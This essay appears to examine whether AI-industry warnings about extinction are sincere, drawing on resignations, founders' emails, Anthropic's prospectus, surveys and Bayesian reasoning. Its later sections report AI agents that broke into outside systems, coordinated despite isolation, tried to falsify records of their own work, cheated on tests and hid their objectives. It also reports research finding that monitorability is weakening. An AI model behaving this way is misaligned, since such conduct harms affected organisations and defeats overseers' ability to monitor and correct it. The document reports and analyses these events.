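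Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger financial risk. When he left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose vested shares as a result. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what Kokotajlo's family owned. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it, and Kokotajlo kept the shares.

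Other well-known departures involved less sacrifice, or a sacrifice that is harder to measure. Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google, ten years after selling it his company. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever founded a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year. Mrinank Sharma, by contrast, said he might study poetry. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that reporters mostly cover researchers who move from one AI company to another and overlook those who leave the industry. Leike may well have moved because he thought he could do more for safety at Anthropic, but an ambitious researcher with no fear of AI might have made the same move.

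### Staff who stayed

Anthropic safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed Coxon's account under their own names while the company was preparing to sell shares. Their colleague Joe Benton did too, calling it "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Hubinger also said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, Nolan reported. This remark is better evidence of sincerity than his estimate of the risk of extinction, which got the headlines. Saying that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone could perhaps help a company sell it, but saying that the company doesn't know how to control a future version would be much less useful for marketing.

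It isn't clear how much these three risked. An employee who gives odds of disaster probably isn't in much danger of losing his job when his chief executive does the same in interviews. But if Hubinger is pretending, he has been doing so for seven years, since before Anthropic existed. In 2019 he was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a system could behave well in training while pursuing a goal of its own.

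The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is weaker evidence of what its signers believe. An employee risks little by signing after the chief executive has. Someone worried about cyberattacks could also support its request to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026) while thinking that talk of extinction is silly.

thezvi noted that only a small share of laboratory staff had signed the letter by the first evening, but a much larger share of the most prominent researchers had. That fits what Marks said about seniority, but the organisers also seem to have started with famous people, which would produce the same pattern. Hardly anyone had signed from SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company. Its researchers may worry less, or they may have thought that signing was riskier there. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff would be more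 informative than the letter, since nobody could gain or lose anything by answering.

### The founders' emails

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many emails that the company's founders sent one another from 2015 onwards. The forum compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces them along with others that OpenAI released itself.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory in which "safety should be a first-class requirement". The Verge (2026) lists that exchange as Exhibit 5 in the trial. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

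OpenAI did not exist when Altman wrote the first of these emails, so he had no product to advertise. But he was courting Musk, who had publicly called AI "our biggest existential threat", and that gave him a reason to sound worried. Altman had written on his blog that February that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The blog post makes it less likely that he adopted the fear to please Musk, though he may have expected Musk to read it.

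The founders thought about publicity. Altman suggested delaying a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running. Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal to ordinary people because "there is a lot of value to having the public root for us".

In January 2016 someone whose name the court redacted warned Musk that publishing AI research freely, which OpenAI was promoting as a safeguard, might increase the risk. Sutskever told his colleagues that openness could help somebody unscrupulous to build an unsafe system, and that OpenAI should share less as AI got closer. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup". They were therefore more worried about openness in private than their public message implied, whereas one would expect people manufacturing fear to exaggerate the danger in public.

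Much of the private fear was about who would control AI. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, because he thought it would be very bad if Google's laboratory won. The following year, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. These emails are good evidence that the founders took powerful AI seriously long before they could sell it, but weaker evidence that they expected it to kill everyone.

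Brockman's private journal is the best evidence for the cynics. In it he wrote about wanting to reach $1 billion and called the nonprofit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. The judge cited these entries when she refused to dismiss the case. They damage his credibility about money and OpenAI's structure, but neither is about whether AI is dangerous, and a person can want a billion dollars and still be frightened of what he is building. When Altman testified in May 2026, the dispute was over whether he or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Either man could be untrustworthy in that way and still fully believe his own warnings.

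Lawyers on both sides also picked the documents that helped them. Nobody outside the case has seen everything the founders wrote.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. In it, Anthropic acknowledged concerns "both within our organization" and outside it that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

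Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement misstates or omits an important fact, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. This discourages companies from hiding a danger far more than from exaggerating one, because an investor who loses money to a concealed risk can sue, but one who bought shares despite an exaggerated warning has usually lost nothing. Lawyers therefore tell companies to list every risk they can think of.

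That habit doesn't fully explain the sentence. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that few companies, if any, have ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Hubinger may be part of the explanation. The website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, Hubinger, its head of alignment science, would be on record contradicting its filing. The company might have included the warning for that reason even if its executives thought he was wrong.

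The dates of the drafts could settle this. Reuters saw the warning in a draft by 28 September, after Hubinger's post, but Anthropic had submitted its first confidential draft in June. Companies have to make those drafts public before they start marketing their shares, so anyone can then check whether the June draft contained the warning.

Several reporters stressed the length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing. It took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But length is a poor measure of fear, as the word counts in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, show. Anthropic's section had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not generally seen as a threat to humanity, came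 second with 50,400.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi's newsletter, read the filing the opposite way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argued that Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The wording supports him, because the sentence attributes the concerns to unnamed people and makes the danger depend on missing safeguards. An investor couldn't tell from it that Dario Amodei, who has publicly given odds of disaster, is one of the worried people.

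Anthropic's prospectus, written for people deciding whether to invest, opened with economic growth and cures for diseases rather than the risk of extinction. This counts against the theory that the company uses extinction warnings as marketing, since a sales pitch would belong in that document. But it also means that Anthropic's executives have warned more boldly in interviews than in the document over which investors could sue them.

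The specific admissions are more convincing than the general warning that some people are concerned. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Outsiders can check claims about what the models did, and investors could sue if Anthropic had got them wrong, but neither is possible with the general warning.

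### Surveys of researchers

AI researchers at universities have little to gain from Anthropic's share price. They were most of the respondents to the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, which found widespread worry about extinction. They answered before AI agents could hack into companies, so their estimates may have changed.

An older, better-documented survey shows how such numbers can mislead. In October 2023, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

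Only about 15% of those invited took part, compared with 17% in the group's 2022 survey, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. In the worst case for the advocates, everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the chance was zero. If 45% of those who replied put it at 10% or more, the worried group would then be about 7% of everyone invited, which is still more than 1,200 researchers.

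Small changes in wording had large effects. As in the 2022 survey, the typical estimate of the risk doubled when the question mentioned people losing control of AI. Random groups of respondents got different versions, so individuals weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. The effect on forecasts of AI's progress was larger. In their combined forecast, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

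These respondents' forecasts moved by 69 years when one word in the question changed, so their beliefs about the future of AI aren't precise. But they can still be honestly worried, and they had no obvious reason to pretend. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. Many critics find Amodei's combination of large hopes and large fears suspicious, but it is common among researchers who have no company to promote.

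### Why they build it anyway

Critics reasonably ask why anyone who thought a product might kill everyone would keep making it. The usual answer, which Altman gave in his first email to Musk, is that somebody will build it regardless, so somebody careful should do it. Marks gave much the same explanation in September, citing commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

A sincere person could reason this way. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless laboratory builds advanced AI first and 15% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with an even chance of winning reduces the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, and that adds three percentage points to both figures, the risk is 20.5%, and the world would have been slightly safer if the newcomer had stayed out.

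The history of the industry suggests that this second effect is large. According to Alberto, Musk founded xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic's founders wanted to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind. The claim about Musk is doubtful, since his quarrel was mainly with OpenAI, but the emails confirm the claim about OpenAI's founders. Each group of founders thought it was the responsible one, and together they created the race they now cite as their reason for not slowing down.

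The argument is also convenient for people who want to build AI anyway. Coxon told Axios he had noticed what "sometimes feels like" an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helps people justify pushing ahead. Mowshowitz says Anthropic told investors that its business would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, the development Hubinger fears most. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 to investigate their models' break-ins, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

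None of this proves that the fear is fake. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, joined the project to build the first atomic bomb because he was afraid that Germany would build one first. He left in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, and almost all of them stayed. Their fear of Germany had been sincere, but by then they had an interesting problem, a team and a government that wanted results, and they no longer needed the original reason to continue.

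A better test of an AI company's sincerity is what it does when it could slow down without losing to a rival. The September proposals for a joint slowdown are some evidence of sincerity, since a company that was only using its rivals as an excuse not to slow down would have little reason to propose that they all do so. Keeping to a joint slowdown after it began to hurt the company's business would be much stronger evidence.

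### Sincere belief and group culture

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a substantial group of laboratory employees, though perhaps not a majority, share Coxon's views. He thinks the laboratories' culture distorts their forecasts, but some of the agreement must come from selection. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI, and they attracted and hired people who were worried too. Hubinger held his views before he joined, and according to Ben Goertzel, so did Coxon. But some of the most frightened employees resign, which reduces the number of worried people who remain. The number of worried people at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of whether what they see at work is frightening. It would be more useful to know how employees' estimates changed after they joined, especially among those who arrived as sceptics.

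The same problem affects researchers outside the companies. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Advocates can take this to mean that people worry once they understand the arguments, but it could equally mean that only people who are already worried read them.

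In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to resolve such differences by having specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, debate for months, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. Neither group changed its estimates much. At the end, the typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the typical superforecaster's 0.38%. Both groups were probably reporting what they believed, since they had money at stake and no product to sell.

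## What a speaker's motive shows about the truth of a warning

A speaker's motive can help show how far to trust their word, but it can't show that what they say is false. Similarly, at least one group in the 2022 forecasting tournament must have been very wrong, and we can't tell which from the fact that the forecasters were honest.

### The genetic fallacy and the appeal to bias

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he had discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. As The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out, the dream is not evidence for or against the ring, and chemists had to test the idea in other ways.

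The subtitle of *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a Prospect article by the science writer Philip Ball, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". This history is doubtful, since Turing and Wiener wrote about machines escaping human control before there was an AI industry. But even if the industry had invented the idea, readers would still have to find out whether it was true.

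LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* counts criticism of a claim's origin as a fallacy only when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. If a reporter made up a death toll, for example, readers have good reason to stop believing the number, though some people may still have died.

Textbooks usually treat an accusation of bias as a fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, in which someone answers an argument by alleging that the speaker has a selfish motive. The philosopher David Hitchcock disputed that classification in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (2006). Another philosopher, Douglas Walton, took a middle position. As Scientific American summarised it, personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be fair when they bear on the point at issue.

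Walton regarded an argument from expert opinion as defeasible, meaning it is reasonable to accept until someone raises a good enough doubt. He listed questions for the listener to ask, such as whether the expert works in the right field, whether other experts agree, whether there is evidence behind the opinion, and whether the expert is trustworthy. A financial interest bears on trustworthiness. An unsatisfactory answer removes a reason to believe the claim without giving the listener a reason to believe the opposite.

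In one of Walton's examples, a woman argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated, and her opponent points out that she runs a coal company. He is entitled to be more suspicious of her, but he hasn't answered anything she said about the damage or the cost of preventing it. The most alarming warnings about acid rain were in fact overstated, so a coal executive could have been partly right.

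A speaker's bias is a much better reason to doubt testimony than to doubt an argument. When Dario Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 25%, his listeners can't inspect how he got the number and have to decide how far to trust him. Readers can assess I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without trusting him, because he states his premises. Many warnings combine testimony and argument. A valid argument may depend on a premise that only insiders can observe, such as how well a laboratory's safety methods work, and bias is a fair objection to such a premise.

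Gary Marcus, who thinks extinction by 2030 is an absurd fantasy, made a similar distinction two days after Coxon's post. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to people on the right who were attacking Coxon's character and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but was speculating about the future.

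C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" in the 1940s for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led him to the mistake. James Lewis's CSIS essay on AI is a clear case, but people who warn about AI do it too. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to a well-known sceptical essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that isn't a reason to think the essay is wrong. The reply does also criticise the essay's arguments.

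### Cheap talk and checkable claims

The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled what a listener can learn from an informed speaker who wants a somewhat different outcome than the listener does. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener must decide what to do without being able to check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker will in effect reveal only a broad range in which the truth lies.

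Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely beforehand, and the speaker wants the public to act as though the danger were five points higher than it is. If he names an exact number, he will add five. The public will learn to subtract five, so he will add ten, and eventually his numbers will convey no information. Under the model's usual assumptions, he can credibly convey at most which of three ranges the danger falls in: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. If he wants the public to overreact by 25 points or more, it can learn nothing from him.

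In theory, when someone who wants more alarm says that a danger is small, the listener learns a good deal, but if they say it is "very serious", it could lie almost anywhere above the middle of the scale. People communicate a little better than this in practice. Many of the laboratory experiments surveyed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) found that speakers told more of the truth than the theory predicts.

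Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) covers the opposite case, in which speakers can keep quiet but can't lie, because the listener can check. If several companies have each tested a product, the one with the best result publishes it. Buyers then assume that the silent companies did worse, so the second best publishes too, and this continues until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. Buyers can learn nearly everything this way, even from sellers they don't trust, if they know that the tests took place.

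Anthropic has made both checkable and uncheckable claims. The British government checked its announcement that a model could find serious software flaws. Its executives' estimates of the odds of catastrophe are what economists call cheap talk, however sincere they are. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes cheap talk and verifiable claims as ends of a continuum. Anthropic's prospectus belongs between them because false statements in it carry legal penalties.

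Milgrom's reasoning also applies to Coxon. Someone who wanted to alarm the public and had frightening evidence would normally show it. Coxon showed no new evidence, so readers could reasonably infer that he had none, unless a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing it.

### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers can show the effect of motive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is serious. Because experts make mistakes, a disinterested expert would have a 90% chance of warning about the danger if it is serious and a 30% chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be serious, and the expert would warn about 90 of those and 270 of the other 900. Of these 360 warnings, 90 would be correct, so hearing one should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 25%.

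The strength of a warning as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Suppose an expert would warn with a probability of 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.3 if it isn't. The ratio is then 3. If the expert instead profits from alarm and would warn with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the warning raises a reader's belief in the danger only from 10% to about 10.5%.

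If a reader gives a warning a 10% chance of being true and an expert's testimony raises that to 25%, learning that the expert stands to gain from the warning should lower the estimate to 10.5%. The drop will feel like a refutation, but it only cancels nearly all of the earlier increase and gives the reader no reason to go below 10%.

To justify a figure below 10%, a critic would have to show that the speaker is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. This could be true of a company with a disappointing model, which may need dramatic publicity more than a company with a good one. But the critic would need evidence about that particular company.

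The same discount applies to people who profit from calm.

| Speaker | Statement | Probability if the danger is serious | Probability if it isn't | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | Warns | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Profits from alarm | Warns | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10.5% |
| Disinterested | Reassures | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| Profits from calm | Reassures | 0.9 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Profits from calm | Warns | 0.1 | 0.05 | 18% |

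Trump had an AI boom to defend, Marc Andreessen and Andrew Ng invest in AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun runs an AI company. If their interests make them about as likely to reassure people whether or not a warning about AI is true, their reassurance should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it is true from 10% to 9.5%.

A warning against the speaker's own interest (the last row) counts for more, so it matters a lot whether warnings help or hurt AI companies. A reader who thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be disinterested or seeking business should put the chance that the warning is true at about 15%.

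None of this shows that 10% is the right starting probability. Someone who starts at one in a million will still be at only about three in a million after hearing the disinterested expert. Most of the disagreement about extinction is over the starting probability, and testimony from either side can do little to settle it.

### Ten warnings from one source

If ten disinterested experts reached the same conclusion independently, their ratios would multiply. Ten warnings with a ratio of 3 each would take the reader from 10% to more than 99.9%. If one expert had studied the danger and the other nine were repeating that expert's conclusion, the reader should stay at 25%.

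Real experts usually fall somewhere between judging independently and simply repeating others, because people who repeat a conclusion sometimes check it first. Suppose each of the nine would repeat the warning 95% of the time if the danger is real and 90% of the time if it isn't. All ten warnings together would bring the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to about 35%, which is much closer to the result for one expert than to the result for ten independent ones.

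The number of insiders who agreed with Coxon is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their views may not have been independent. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton worked for the same company and had probably read many of the same papers.

Sceptics' testimony also overlaps. The columnists who in September called the alarm an election ploy wrote within days of one another about the same few events, and David Sacks's account of the donor network came largely from Nirit Weiss-Blatt. A dozen columns that rely on her work should count as little more evidence than her work alone.

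Independent evidence is more likely to come from people with different employers, different methods and different things to gain.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the warners

Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents in its systems before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Three outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scoring them.

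METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, used to work for Open Philanthropy, so Sacks could count her as part of the network he complains about. But OpenAI's own account was also unflattering. According to Interconnects, it showed the misbehaviour developing over months, and in some cases the company didn't learn of a hack for weeks.

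The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents with internet access took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that models from both companies powered the agents. AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by 1 October. A government laboratory would gain very little by inventing an embarrassing security failure.

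Less dramatic cheating is common. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had tried to cheat across its tests of their capabilities, and it called its figures lower bounds because its detector may have missed some attempts. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also found agents cheating, for example by looking up information that a test wasn't supposed to give them. NIST is part of an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate.

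In December the security company Gray Swan published the first results of its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

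Gray Swan sells AI security, so it benefits if customers worry. It also keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them but prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly. Its results are still more useful than another warning, because they distinguish between companies. Gray Swan reports that some of the newest models hardly cheat, which someone who only wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to do.

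The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states the natural worry about such results. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that gives this worry some support. In the study, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. But the tracker measures cheating on ordinary tasks, so its scores are only indirect evidence of what a model would do with real power.

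Cheating can also spread among agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so catching one agent is not enough if others have already seen what it did.

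Developers' main protection is to watch what agents do and stop them before they cause harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This makes Gray Swan's low scores harder to interpret, because the newest models may be getting harder to catch rather than behaving better.

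### How far this is from extinction

Together, these findings are strong evidence that developers don't fully control their current systems. They come from two governments, a security company, an academic-style experiment and the victim of a break-in, so it would be hard to explain them all by one motive.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that predates the July break-in, includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in any listed incident effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also judged that setting up a rogue system able to survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed. The July agents went somewhat further by looking for ways to falsify the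 records of their own work, but Hugging Face still contained them.

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They thought nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone. They couldn't rule out extinction by the other two means, but thought it would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, deceive people while it prepared, and keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about deception but hardly any about the other three requirements.

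Advocates can reply that existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control, which wouldn't require anyone to die. Causing that would take less capability than causing extinction, but today's agents are still far from able to do it.

Incidents like these would be very likely if the extinction warnings were right, but also fairly likely if they were wrong. Developers train agents by rewarding success, and an agent trained that way may look for shortcuts whether or not its successors could ever threaten humanity. If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the incidents would raise a reader's belief in the warnings from 10% to about 14%. A reader who had expected developers to have these systems firmly under control should raise their belief by more.

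### The sceptics' arguments about the danger itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word is less dismissive than it sounds. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They argue that powerful technologies take decades to change society because hospitals, banks and armies have good reason to adopt them slowly. Meanwhile, they think, people can keep AI under control by limiting what it may do, even if nobody can guarantee that it has the right goals.

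They also answer Wiener's bottle factory example. A system has to perform well at smaller jobs before anyone lets it run a factory, and one that takes its orders absurdly literally will fail at those jobs first. A catastrophe would therefore require many organisations to ignore many earlier failures.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their position, which they planned to expand into a book for 2027. They stressed that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned readers disappointed by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, not to treat their disappointment as proof of the theory. This was sensible advice, as AI improved very quickly over the next year. According to Lee Vinsel, their prediction of slow adoption has held up better than any expectation of slow progress. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026),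 remarks published in November, he described people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

The Hugging Face break-in counts against the argument about smaller jobs, because the agents were still taking a test and nobody had given them a job or any responsibility outside it. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a system that causes harm from inside the laboratory. But the response looked fairly normal. The victim's security team dealt with the intrusion, investigators published their findings, and AISI tightened its own controls after a similar failure, much as airlines and regulators do after a crash.

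*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve, and that control without alignment is enough. The last claim is probably the most important. Control is a reasonable substitute for alignment while people can see what a system is doing and can stop it. AISI's December findings suggest that it is getting harder to see what systems are doing.

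Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who blogs about technology, makes a different complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026). He treats risk as the product of three factors: the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed things are. The exposure is enormous, since it includes everyone alive and all their descendants. But the hazard is given only as "AI", which he considers far too vague for a claim about extinction. He also asks what outcome could be "similarly bad", a phrase he takes from Samuel Marks.

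Advocates often answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. The comparison is fair but limited, because we know from countless games that champions beat beginners, and we have no such record for superintelligent machines and humanity. Benthall is right that a vague hazard is harder to estimate, but that is a reason to distrust very low estimates as well as high ones.

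Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on organisations holding back systems that fail their tests, and outsiders can see whether they do. AISI and OpenAI both paused some work after their agents misbehaved, but only briefly. If a laboratory withheld a profitable model for months because the model kept cheating, while competitors sold theirs, that would be much better evidence that ordinary caution is enough.
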